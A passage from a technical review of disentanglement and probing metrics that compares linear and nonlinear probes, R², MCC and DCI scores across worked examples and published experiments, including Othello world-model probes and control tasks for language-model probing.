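Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the trained network but relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. With the original labels, linear probes did not exceed 75.0% accuracy in any layer, while nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a network of the same design and found nearly the same pattern. Their linear probes reached about 75% in every layer with the old labels and between 90.8% and 99.5% with the new ones.

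The difference arises because a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whether the move number is odd. Black is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white is "mine" on even-numbered ones. A linear probe may be able to read both of these and still be unable to combine them. The 75% figure fits this account. An Othello board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so over 60 moves it is on average 54% full. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

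Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also had evidence that the network uses the information in the new labels to predict moves. To change the owner of a disc, they added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced errors from 2.72 per position to 0.10. In Hazineh and colleagues' experiments, similar interventions had no effect in the last two layers, where their linear probe was at or near its most accurate. A probe can therefore easily read a variable from a layer that no longer uses it to predict the move.

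Such evidence matters because relabelling can make almost any code count as linear. The curved scale becomes perfectly linear if the researcher defines the factor as z¹⁵. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the same issue with a neuron that stores the square of a distance. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance, but a linear one of the squared distance that appears in Newton's law of gravitation. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". Researchers should therefore choose the labels for a disentanglement benchmark for reasons independent of the probe's score, such as the geometry of a rotating joint.

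### When a low linear score is the right answer

Defenders of linear probes can accept these calculations and still argue that 0.32 is the correct score for z¹⁵ if the question is how well a weighted sum can read the factor. Carbonneau and colleagues agree that metrics which penalise nonlinear relations are best when an application expects a linear one. A user who adjusts a generated image by moving a slider along one code dimension may only need a curve that always rises, but a nearly linear curve is easier to control.

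The limited precision of codes also supports the reply. The fifteenth-power code determines its factor only if the code is exact. Factor values between −0.7 and 0.7 all have codes within 0.005 of zero, so random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would make most of them indistinguishable to any probe. The low linear score therefore coincides with information that is easily lost to noise. This argument does not apply to the angle or the exclusive-or, whose codes keep different factor values well apart, so their low scores reflect only the form of the relation between code and factor.

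The reply fails when the claim under test does not guarantee linearity. Joshi and colleagues make this point about theorems that guarantee a model will recover the true factors. Some theorems guarantee recovery up to an invertible linear map, so linear R² is a suitable check. Others guarantee only that each code dimension will be a smooth, invertible function of one factor. A model that returned the cube of every uniformly distributed factor would fully satisfy such a theorem and still have an R² of 0.84. Kutluozen and colleagues similarly warn that their own linear tests of a representation's geometry will give a low score to a factor that a model encodes faithfully along a curved surface.

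## Faults in a code that a linear probe does not register

A code can also have a serious fault and still get a perfect score from a linear probe. The score depends only on whether some weighted sum of the code's dimensions predicts each factor, regardless of how the factors are divided among those dimensions. When the factors are correlated, a code may even score well on a factor it does not contain.

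### Mixing that leaves the linear score unchanged

That a linear probe does equally well on a code c and on c′ = Ac, for any invertible matrix A, takes only a few lines to prove. A linear probe on c predicts a factor as ẑ = wᵀc + v, where w holds the weights and v is a constant. Give the probe on c′ the weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the same constant. Its prediction is

w′ᵀc′ + v = wᵀA⁻¹Ac + v = wᵀc + v,

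which is the same number for every image. The same argument with A and A⁻¹ exchanged turns any probe on c′ into an equivalent probe on c, so the two codes allow exactly the same sets of predictions. Unpenalised least squares chooses the predictions closest to the training targets, and therefore makes the same choice for both codes. As long as the best fit is unique, which requires more training images than code dimensions, R² on unseen images is also identical.

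A rotation by 45 degrees shows how much this can hide. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors with mean zero and variance one, and let

c₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, c₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

In the code z₁ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2 and z₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2, both dimensions depend equally on both factors. Each factor is still a linear combination of z₁ and z₂, so a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 1. All four probe weights have an absolute value of 0.71, so every entry of the normalised factor-code matrix is 1/2. Each row and column therefore has the maximum entropy of one bit, and disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) are both 0 even though informativeness is perfect.

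Smaller rotations also lower D and C. At 10 degrees, the larger weight accounts for 85% of each row and column, and both scores are 0.39. R² is 1 at every angle.

If the factors are Gaussian, the rotation cannot be detected from the distribution of the codes either, because the rotated pair has exactly the same distribution as the original pair. This is a simple case of the problem behind Locatello and colleagues' proof that an encoder cannot learn disentangled codes just by matching the distribution of the data.

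Zhang and Sugiyama included a rotation among the codes they built to test metrics. With boosted trees, the rotation scored 0.40 for both disentanglement and completeness, and 1.00 for informativeness. Their linear regression also fitted the factors perfectly. With either probe, the mixing showed up only in the importances.

Trained encoders can have the same fault. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* applied independent component analysis, which looks for a linear transformation that makes the dimensions independent, to the codes of a plain autoencoder. This step alone gave state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks. If the transformation is invertible, an unpenalised linear probe scores the same before and after it.

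Whether the mixing matters depends on how the code is used. Changing an object's colour by adjusting a single code dimension requires the separated code, but an unpenalised linear model for a later task does equally well with the mixed one.

### What a penalty changes

The proof fails once the probe is penalised for large weights, because w and w′ can have different penalties. The lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. When the code dimensions are uncorrelated and have variance one, it shrinks each ordinary regression weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. For a code that stores z₁ in a dimension of its own, this gives R² = 1 − λ². In the rotated code, two weights shrink instead of one, so R² = 1 − 2λ² until both reach zero.

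With λ = 0.5, R² is therefore 0.75 for the original code and 0.50 for the rotated one. With λ = 0.8, the values are 0.36 and 0. The gap grows when the code spreads a factor over more dimensions. If ten dimensions share a factor equally, even λ = 0.1 reduces R² to 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a single dimension.

The gap depends on the penalty as well as the code, so it is a poor measure of mixing. If the researcher chooses λ on validation images and has plenty of noise-free training data, the best λ is close to zero, and both codes then get almost the same lasso score.

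Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation does not change. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) leaves the sum at about 1. Ng proved the corresponding result for logistic regression in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004). The proof relies on Mᵀ being the inverse of M, which is true of rotations but not of invertible matrices in general.

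Other kinds of mixing do lower a ridge probe's score. Suppose c₁ = z₁ and c₂ = z₁ + 0.1z₂. Then z₂ = 10(c₂ − c₁), so an unpenalised probe recovers z₂ exactly, but with large weights of opposite sign. If the researcher scales both dimensions to variance one and adds 0.01 times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error, R² for z₂ drops to about 0.55. With the same penalty, R² is 0.9999 if z₂ has its own dimension.

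Ng also lists neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotation-invariant, provided that their random starting weights favour no direction, so replacing a linear probe with such a network would not reveal that a code had been rotated. Decision trees that split on one dimension at a time are not rotation-invariant, and neither is logistic regression with a lasso-type penalty.

The difference is largest when training data are scarce. Ng trained both kinds of penalised logistic regression on 100 examples in which only one of up to 1,000 features mattered. The lasso-type model kept its error low, while the ridge-type model's error approached 50%, the level of guessing. A lasso probe trained on few images can therefore favour a code that gives each factor its own dimension, even if that code holds no more information than another.

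### A leak outside the weighted sum

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) describes a fault that does not appear even in a linear probe's weights, where the exclusive-or of other dimensions holds a second copy of a factor. Suppose two independent factors, g₀ and g₁, are fair coin flips, and the three dimensions of a code are g₀, g₁ and their exclusive-or. The third dimension is uncorrelated with both factors, so the linear probes give it no weight. The code gets perfect scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, although its third dimension changes whenever only one factor changes.

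A researcher who deleted the first dimension to remove g₀ from the code would find a linear R² of 0 for g₀ and might conclude that the deletion had worked, even though the two remaining dimensions still determine g₀ exactly. A nonlinear probe could detect this after the deletion, but before the deletion even a decision tree would not need the third dimension, because the first already predicts g₀ perfectly.

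### Discarded factors that a probe can still predict

In the examples so far, the code keeps all the information about the factors. When factors are correlated, a probe can also score well on a factor that the encoder has discarded.

Let z₁ and z₂ be jointly Gaussian, each with mean zero and variance one, and let their correlation be ρ. Then

z₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) e,

where e is independent of z₁. An encoder that keeps only z₁ loses e completely, but a linear probe can still predict z₂ as ρz₁, with R² = ρ². At ρ = 0.7, R² is 1 for the first factor and 0.49 for the second, so average informativeness is about 0.75. At ρ = 0.9 it is about 0.91. With independent factors, the same encoder would score 0.5. A more powerful probe cannot reveal the loss, because ρz₁ is the best possible prediction of z₂ from this code.

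Testing the probe on images in which the two factors vary independently, as they do in MPI3D, can reveal this fault. A probe fitted at ρ = 0.7 still predicts 0.7z₁ on those images, so its mean squared error is 1 + 0.49, and R² for z₂ falls to −0.49, which is worse than always guessing the average.

Averaging over many factors makes such problems harder to see. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained encoders on images in which two factors were correlated. The standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger, whether or not the test images had the correlation. On the two correlated factors alone, DCI tracked the mixing that remained, while the other metrics showed weak trends or none.

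Correlations often arise because one factor causes another. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, consider z₂ = az₁ + e, where the noise e is independent of z₁, and a code ĉ that should contain only z₁. They show that

R²(z₂, ĉ) = [a² Var(z₁) / (a² Var(z₁) + Var(e))] × R²(z₁, ĉ).

The fraction in brackets is the squared correlation between the two factors, so ρ² is the special case in which the code captures z₁ perfectly. If the noise is small, R² for z₂ is nearly as high as for z₁, although the code has no information about z₂ beyond what z₁ provides. Yao and colleagues conclude that R² is "a metric for predictability, not for identifiability", meaning that it does not show which factors the code has recovered.

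They tested the argument in a simulation with three hidden, causally related factors. The task was to estimate the effect of one observed variable on another while adjusting for z₁, which influences both. They compared a well-trained code for z₁, an undertrained one, and a copy of the well-trained code corrupted by mixing in z₂ and z₃.

| Code | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ | Mismatches (T-MEX) |
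|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 | 0.12 |
| Insufficiently trained | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 | 1.18 |
| Corrupted | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 | 2.00 |

The well-trained code contains only one of the three factors, yet its average R² is 0.85. The corrupted code contains more of z₂ and z₃, but predicts both less well.

The last column shows T-MEX, Yao and colleagues' own score. For each factor and each part of the code, a statistical test checks whether the two are still dependent given the other factors. T-MEX counts the results that differ from the expected pattern, so lower is better. It followed the error in the estimated effect closely, whereas R² did not. Its reliability depends on the statistical test, which can miss a real dependence when there are few samples.

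*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) also replaces the usual metrics because they assume independent factors. It measures sufficiency (roughly, whether the code keeps all the information about a factor) and minimality (roughly, whether it keeps anything else).

### The mean correlation coefficient

For K factors and at least as many code dimensions, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is

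MCC = (1/K) max Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))|,

where the maximum is over all pairings π that give each factor its own dimension. On the 45-degree rotation of independent factors, every correlation has an absolute size of 0.71, so MCC is 0.71. It registers the mixing, but much more mildly than a disentanglement score of 0.

Correlated factors can hide the mixing from MCC as well. Yao and colleagues state that a code mixing two causally related factors would reach an MCC of 1, but a derivation by Joshi and colleagues shows that this happens only in the limit. In their example, the code stores one factor alone and mixes the other two as z₂ + εz₃ and εz₂ + z₃, where ε is between 0 and 1. If z₂ and z₃ have correlation ρ, then

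MCC = (1/3) [1 + 2(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ)].

For ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.93 when the two factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1.

The direction of the error depends on the mixture. On the 45-degree rotation, MCC falls from 0.71 towards 0.5 as ρ approaches 1, because the second dimension is a difference between the factors and its correlation with each factor shrinks.

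### Codes with known faults

Joshi and colleagues calculated their codes from formulas instead of training encoders, to separate errors in the metrics from failures of training. They rescaled, mixed, dropped or duplicated factors, and also generated codes of pure noise. Most experiments used 1,000 samples of five or ten factors, with 80% of the samples for fitting any probe and the rest for testing. They then judged whether each metric had four properties they considered desirable.

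| Desired property | R² | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations among factors do not change the score | Yes | No | Partly |
| The score is 1 if the code recovers every factor that varies freely, and lower otherwise | Partly | No | Partly |
| Extra code dimensions do not change the score | No | No | No |
| A random code scores about 0 | Yes | No | Partly |

The "yes" for R² in the first row is overstated. It is based on codes that rescale or linearly mix the factors. These codes keep every factor, so a linear probe has an R² of 1 whatever the correlation. But Joshi and colleagues define the property for every encoder, including those that drop factors. The encoder that keeps only z₁ is a counterexample, since its average R² rises from 0.5 to about 0.75 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.7. They also report in their appendix that correlations raise R² when factors are missing. Their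 advice to prefer R² for correlated factors is therefore sound for checking whether a code that keeps every factor is a linear mixture, but not for detecting missing factors.

On the mixed codes, MCC rose with the correlation, to as high as 0.97, while DCI disentanglement was near zero for almost any mixing. Joshi and colleagues count the low DCI scores as false negatives because the information is intact, but the scores are correct for a user who wants separate dimensions.

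Dropping independent factors from the code widened the gap between MCC and R². With only one of ten factors left, MCC was still 1, because it averages only over the factors that have a match in the code. R² was about 0.1, the share of factors that remained. When the missing factor was the cube of one that the code kept, R² correctly stayed near 1, because no information was lost.

Joshi and colleagues report conflicting results for DCI disentanglement. They prove that it tends to 1 when the code stores the remaining factors separately, since the probes for lost factors assign no importance to any dimension. But in one of their experiments, the score declined steadily as they removed independent factors. Normalisation may explain the conflict, because standard tree importances add up to 1 for each factor, however badly the trees predict it. If only one dimension remains, it has an importance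 of 1 for all ten factors, and disentanglement is 0.

Adding code dimensions produced a different error for each metric:

- When every dimension was a linear mixture of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. The larger code was no better separated.
- When several dimensions shared each factor, for example as its sine and cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, because no dimension served two factors.
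- When the code contained a curved version of each factor plus extra nonlinear functions of several factors, R² collapsed.

The collapse of R² for the larger codes must come from fitting the probe to a limited sample, not from the codes containing less. A probe can give the extra dimensions no weight, so adding dimensions to a code cannot lower the best achievable R². Only exact, rescaled copies of the factors left all the metrics stable.

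It is unclear which of these R² values came from a linear probe. Joshi and colleagues specify linear regression in their definition of the metric and in their appendix's list of metrics, but they describe a nonlinear probe in their discussion of dropped factors and in their appendix on random codes. The choice should make little difference when the factors are independent and the code rescales, linearly mixes or drops them. It matters more for the curved codes and for the test in which one factor is a function of two others. If that function is the product of two independent factors with mean zero, a linear probe must miss it, but a flexible probe with enough samples could learn it. Their finding that R² cannot recognise this kind of redundancy may therefore apply only to linear R².

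### Scores on random codes

R² on unseen samples is the least inflated by noise of the three metrics. If a code has L dimensions of pure noise and the researcher has N samples, an unpenalised linear probe has an expected R² of about L/N on its training data, or 0.5 when there are half as many dimensions as samples. On new samples, the probe's weights have no predictive value, so R² is zero or negative on average.

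MCC has no such check, because it uses the same samples to choose the best pairs and to measure their correlations. The correlation between two unrelated variables typically differs from zero by about 1/√N. The largest of L such correlations is about √(2 ln L / N), which Joshi and colleagues use as a rough lower bound on the MCC of a random code. The scores they measured were higher, at about 0.3 with one dimension for every ten samples and 0.95 with as many dimensions as samples.

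They conclude that the inflation depends on the ratio L/N and warn against using MCC when this ratio exceeds 0.1. Their formula does not support such a simple rule. A code with 10 dimensions and 20 samples has the same ratio as one with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, but the formula gives 0.48 for the first and 0.08 for the second. The number of samples matters much more than the number of dimensions. Their other recommendation, to score a random code of the same size alongside the real one, works without the formula.

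Choosing the pairs on one half of the data and measuring the correlations on the other would remove most of the inflation from MCC. R² can also be inflated when calculated on the training samples. The scale also matters. Zhang and Sugiyama convert a linear probe's mean squared error x into a score of e⁻ˣ, which gives both a random code and a constant one 0.90, although their R² on unseen samples would be about zero.

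## How the choice of predictor changes disentanglement scores

The disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) scores are computed from the importances in the factor-code matrix, so they depend on the predictor that supplies them. Eastwood and Williams scored four teapot codes with both the lasso and a random forest. The codes came from a standard VAE, a β-VAE, principal component analysis (PCA, a linear compression method), and InfoGAN, an image generator trained to make its code recoverable from its images.

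| Code | D, lasso | D, forest | C, lasso | C, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Every score is 0.13 to 0.24 higher with the forest than with the lasso. InfoGAN stays first and PCA last, but the VAE and the β-VAE swap places. Unlike the lasso, the forest can fit nonlinear relations. It also measures importance differently, by counting splits instead of using the size of weights. Either difference could have raised the scores.

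### How each predictor assigns importance

When several code dimensions carry the same information, the lasso tends to use one and drop the rest because of its penalty. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this with eight-dimensional codes that stored each factor in two or four identical dimensions. The lasso gave both codes a completeness of 1.0, as if each factor had a single dimension. Dividing importance evenly among the identical dimensions would give 0.67 and 0.33, and the random forest came close, with 0.7 and 0.4.

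*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) abandoned the lasso because its penalty coefficient strongly affected the DCI scores, and used plain linear regression with permutation importance instead. Permutation importance shuffles one dimension's values across the images and measures how much the predictions worsen.

Measuring importance by permutation instead of by absolute weight can change D considerably, even when the probe stays the same. If the code dimensions are uncorrelated and have variance one, shuffling a dimension raises a linear regression's mean squared error by twice that dimension's squared weight. Importance is then proportional to the squared weight, so small weights count for less. For the two-factor code rotated by 10 degrees, D is 0.39 with absolute weights and 0.80 with permutation importance.

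In a decision tree, a dimension's importance is the total reduction in impurity from all splits on it, with more weight for splits that affect more images. Impurity is how mixed the factor's values are within a group of images. For a categorical factor, the usual measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two images drawn at random from the group have different values. For a continuous factor, it is the variance. If two dimensions are exact copies, a forest tends to divide the importance between them. If one is slightly more predictive, the trees tend to split on it first, which leaves little impurity for the other to reduce, so a small difference in predictive value can become a large difference in importance.

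The 2020 version of SAP uses a support vector machine (SVM) to predict a factor from one code dimension at a time, and enters the SVM's accuracy on test images in the matrix. Two copies of a dimension therefore both get full credit, as they do with mutual information, which is also calculated for one dimension at a time.

For neural network probes, Eastwood and colleagues used SAGE, a method that Covert, Lundberg and Lee published in 2020. SAGE applies Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It gives a trained probe the code dimensions one by one, in random order, and records how much each new dimension improves the predictions. A dimension's importance is the average of these improvements over many orders. When a factor is the exclusive-or of two bits, the predictions improve only when the second bit is added. Each bit comes second in half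 the orders on average, so each gets half the credit.

Eastwood and colleagues hid a dimension by replacing its value with values sampled from other images. If the dimensions are correlated, this can give the probe combinations of values that no real image would produce. If the code contains two copies of a dimension and the probe uses only one, the unused copy gets no credit. SAGE can also give zero importance to a dimension the probe uses, if that dimension improves some predictions and worsens others by the same amount. Eastwood and colleagues point out that Gini importance does not have this problem.

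*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) proposes that a feature with predictive information should get positive importance even when other features make it redundant. The lasso breaks this rule when it drops one of two duplicate features. The rule suits completeness, which should count every dimension that carries a factor. It suits disentanglement less well when the factors are correlated, because a dimension that stores only z₁ also helps to predict z₂, so the rule gives it importance for both factors.

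Joshi and colleagues found that even when a code stored every factor separately, DCI disentanglement (D) fell below 1 if one factor was a function of another. More samples did not remove the drop, but it was smaller with 20 factors than with five. A simple calculation gives the same pattern. If the probes for the two related factors divide their importance equally between the two corresponding dimensions, D is 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with 20.

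### The 2020 comparison of matrices and aggregation rules

Locatello and colleagues describe two models trained on Shapes3D, a set of rendered images of a coloured object in a room. The models looked similarly disentangled when the researchers varied one code dimension at a time. But the first model scored higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33), while the second scored higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77). The two metrics differ both in how they fill in the factor-code matrix and in how they reduce it to a single number.

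To separate these two causes, Locatello and colleagues filled in the matrix three ways, using GBT importances, mutual information and SVM accuracy. They then applied every aggregation rule to each matrix and compared the resulting rankings of their trained models.

When applied to the same matrix, the MIG, SAP and DCI completeness rules always gave similar rankings, while DCI disentanglement agreed less with MIG and SAP. This is expected because MIG and SAP mainly measure completeness. But when each metric used its own matrix, MIG agreed more closely with DCI disentanglement than with SAP, because the different matrices hid the similarity between the MIG and SAP rules.

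Locatello and colleagues attribute the weak agreement between MIG and SAP to the SVM matrix. In a model they examined closely, the SVM matrix shared some of its largest entries with the other two matrices but had a longer tail of smaller entries. They suggest, but did not test, that this tail comes from chance correlations and optimisation problems, because the method fits a separate threshold for each dimension-factor pair.

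Another likely contributor is that a classifier has nonzero accuracy even on an irrelevant dimension, because it can guess. Suppose two independent factors are fair coin flips and each has its own code dimension. Each dimension predicts its own factor with an accuracy of 1 and the other with an accuracy of 0.5. The DCI rule gives this perfectly disentangled code D = 0.08 when applied to these accuracies, but D = 1 when applied to mutual information. A nonlinear classifier that used one dimension at a time would have the same problem. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* includes a normalised version of accuracy that gives pure noise an importance of zero.

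The GBT and mutual information matrices also gave different results. For the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI disentanglement, object colour and object size appeared to be the most entangled factors when measured by GBT importances, but wall colour and viewing angle did when measured by mutual information. On dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes, and on a coloured version of it, some factors appeared entangled whichever matrix the researchers used. On the other datasets, the matrices often differed on which factors were entangled.

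How much these differences affected the model rankings depended on the dataset. The MIG and SAP rules were more stable across matrices than DCI disentanglement and modularity, probably because MIG and SAP use only the gap between a factor's two largest entries. A long tail does not affect this gap, and a constant added to every entry cancels out. The entropy in the DCI rule depends on all the entries.

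Locatello and colleagues nevertheless recommend the DCI rule, with either GBT importances or mutual information and "ideally both". It is reasonable for them to prefer a less stable rule, because MIG and SAP do not penalise a dimension that carries several factors. But the choice of matrix can change a DCI ranking, so a result from one matrix needs checking against another.

### Three nonlinear probes on the same codes

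Eastwood and colleagues scored fixed codes for MPI3D with three kinds of probe that can fit nonlinear relations: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), random Fourier features (RFF) and random forests. The MLPs are neural networks with two hidden layers, except for the smallest version, which is linear. The RFF probes pass the code through many random wave functions and then fit a linear model to the results. They measured importance with SAGE for the MLP and RFF probes and with Gini importance for the forests.

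| Code | Dimensions | D, MLP | D, RFF | D, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors with added noise | 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Linear mixture of the factors | 7 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| VAE | 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 10 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels | About 12,000 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

The β-VAE's disentanglement score is about twice that of the raw pixels with the MLP, but only about half with the forest. Differences in predictive success cannot explain this reversal, because informativeness for the pixels was between 0.96 and 0.99 with all three probes. Chance variation between runs is also too small to explain it, with standard deviations below 0.05.

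The completeness scores (C) suggest a possible explanation. For raw pixels, C was 0.16 with the MLP and 0.41 with the forest. If the images have 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, the code has 12,288 dimensions. These scores then correspond to each factor's importance being spread evenly over about 2,700 dimensions with the MLP and about 260 with the forest.

Such a concentration could produce a high D by itself. If the forest used 260 random dimensions for each of the seven factors, most of those dimensions would be used for only one factor, and D would be about 0.96. The forest's 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that the pixels separate the factors. Some of the score may still reflect real separation, since a pixel in the corner may depend mainly on the background colour. This explanation is inferred from the published scores, and Eastwood and colleagues did not test it.

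*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) provides more direct evidence that tree importances favour large codes. On dSprites, the GBT version of DCI gave a randomly initialised 1,000-dimensional encoder a D of 0.20, higher than the 0.12 of a trained ten-dimensional VAE variant. When the researchers applied the same aggregation rule to a mutual information matrix, the random encoder scored 0.04 and the trained model 0.15. They argue that the trees raise the scores of large codes by concentrating importance on a few dimensions.

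When a code changes, D can rise with one matrix and fall with the other. The same researchers took a 1,000-dimensional code from BYOL, a method that trains an encoder to represent two altered versions of an image similarly, and kept only the two most disentangled dimensions for each factor. On dSprites, D fell from 0.67 to 0.45 with GBT importances but rose from 0.31 to 0.54 with mutual information. Part of the rise comes from using mutual information to select the dimensions. The researchers attribute the fall to lost information, which makes the trees rely on dimensions that mainly represent other factors.

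Part of the disagreement is about whether unused dimensions should count. In an example from the same study, two binary factors each have their own dimension, and every other dimension stores their average. With 1,000 dimensions, a predictor that uses only the two clean ones gives D = 1. A mutual information matrix gives D = 0.002, because almost all the importance falls on the 998 mixed dimensions. The high score is useful to someone who plans to pick out the clean dimensions, but it is misleading as a description of the whole code.

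Code size does not explain all the results. On Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, replacing the MLP with the forest raised D only from 0.39 to 0.53 for raw pixels and slightly lowered it, from 0.22 to 0.20, for the 512-dimensional ResNet code. Eastwood and colleagues also switched from SAGE to Gini importance when they moved to the forest, so the effects of the probe and the importance measure are hard to separate. The MLP and RFF probes both used SAGE and still differed by 0.15 on the MPI3D pixels. Computing SAGE values for the forest would show how much of the remaining gap comes from Gini importance.

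### How far linearity is to blame

Linearity is clearly the problem when a dimension determines a factor but has no linear correlation with it, as in the relabelled four-value code. But the teapot results suggest that linearity explains only part of the difference between the lasso and the forest. For the β-VAE, the errors in predicting the teapot's horizontal angle, which covers a full circle, correspond to an R² of 0.36 for the lasso and 0.97 for the forest. Switching from the lasso to the forest raised completeness for the angle from 0.14 to 0.28. It raised completeness for the amount of red even more, from 0.70 to 0.90, although the lasso already had an R² of about 0.96 for red. Since a linear model already captured nearly all the variation in red, much of that increase probably comes from how the forest assigns importance.

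The choice among nonlinear probes mattered less on the small learned codes for MPI3D. D varied by at most 0.07 for the VAE and the β-VAE, whereas switching from lasso to forest on the teapot codes raised it by 0.16 to 0.24. This comparison is rough because the datasets and importance measures differ, but it suggests that the lasso's absolute weights in particular distort scores for small codes. Replacing the lasso with a nonlinear predictor does not solve the problem for large codes, since D for raw pixels still ranged from 0.22 to 0.84 across nonlinear probes.

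Researchers still often rely on one predictor. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) calculates DCI disentanglement from GBT importances alone, although it also reports MIG. Adding a mutual information matrix would take little time. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* reports that, for a 1,000-dimensional BYOL code on Cars3D, the GBT version of DCI took more than 14 hours and the mutual information version took less than 20 seconds on the same machine.

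## What nonlinear probes add and where they mislead

Replacing a linear probe with a nonlinear one often raises the informativeness score. In research on language models, the factor is usually a property of a word, such as its part of speech. Researchers in that field disagree about whether the higher score shows more of what the code contains or only what a strong probe can learn by itself.

### The case for the best-performing probe

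Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always choose the probe that performs best, however complex it is. They start from the definition of mutual information between a factor z and a code c,

I(z; c) = H(z) − H(z | c),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the factor before seeing the code and H(z | c) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe that gives a probability for each possible value has an average loss, the cross-entropy, which is high when it gives the true value a low probability. This loss equals H(z | c) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the correct ones. Since the penalty is never negative,

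I(z; c) ≥ H(z) − loss.

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the code, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Object shape in MPI3D has an entropy of 2.58 bits. If a linear probe has a loss of 1.2 bits and a neural network has a loss of 0.4, their lower bounds on the code's information about shape are 1.38 and 2.18 bits.

R² gives a similar bound for a continuous factor. If the factor is uniformly distributed and the researcher models the probe's errors as Gaussian, the code holds at least ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) − 0.25 bits about it. For the teapot's horizontal angle, the lasso's R² of 0.36 on the β-VAE code gives a lower bound of less than 0.1 bits, while the forest's 0.97 gives about 2.3.

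The bound applies to the loss on new data. A large probe that memorises its training examples can have a low training loss but a high loss on unseen images, so the largest probe is not necessarily the best. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) uses the loss on held-out data to choose probes that identify which dimensions of a representation carry a property. It acknowledges that this criterion measures how much information a probe finds, whereas the research question is whether the information is concentrated or spread out. The DCI scores have the same problem, since the probe with the best informativeness score may not assign the most accurate importances.

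A weak bound is also hard to interpret. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the true mutual information is intractable. A researcher who sees a high loss therefore cannot tell how much of it comes from missing information and how much from a poor probe.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed their random-label test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* on ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence the word appears in. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

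The control task assigns a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary and keeps it fixed, so if "dog" receives the tag for a verb, it has that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
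|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by only 0.1 percentage points on the real tags, but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real task could come from memorisation. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, reaching 71.2% accuracy on the random tags. Shrinking the network's hidden layer made it more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

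Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of representations by accuracy. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that information theory gives no way to distinguish a representation that encodes the structure from a probe that has learned the task, because a probe can only predict the tags from information in its input. This is correct for the amount of information, but selectivity doesn't measure that amount, since the same ELMo vectors have a selectivity of 26.0 with one probe and 4.5 with another.

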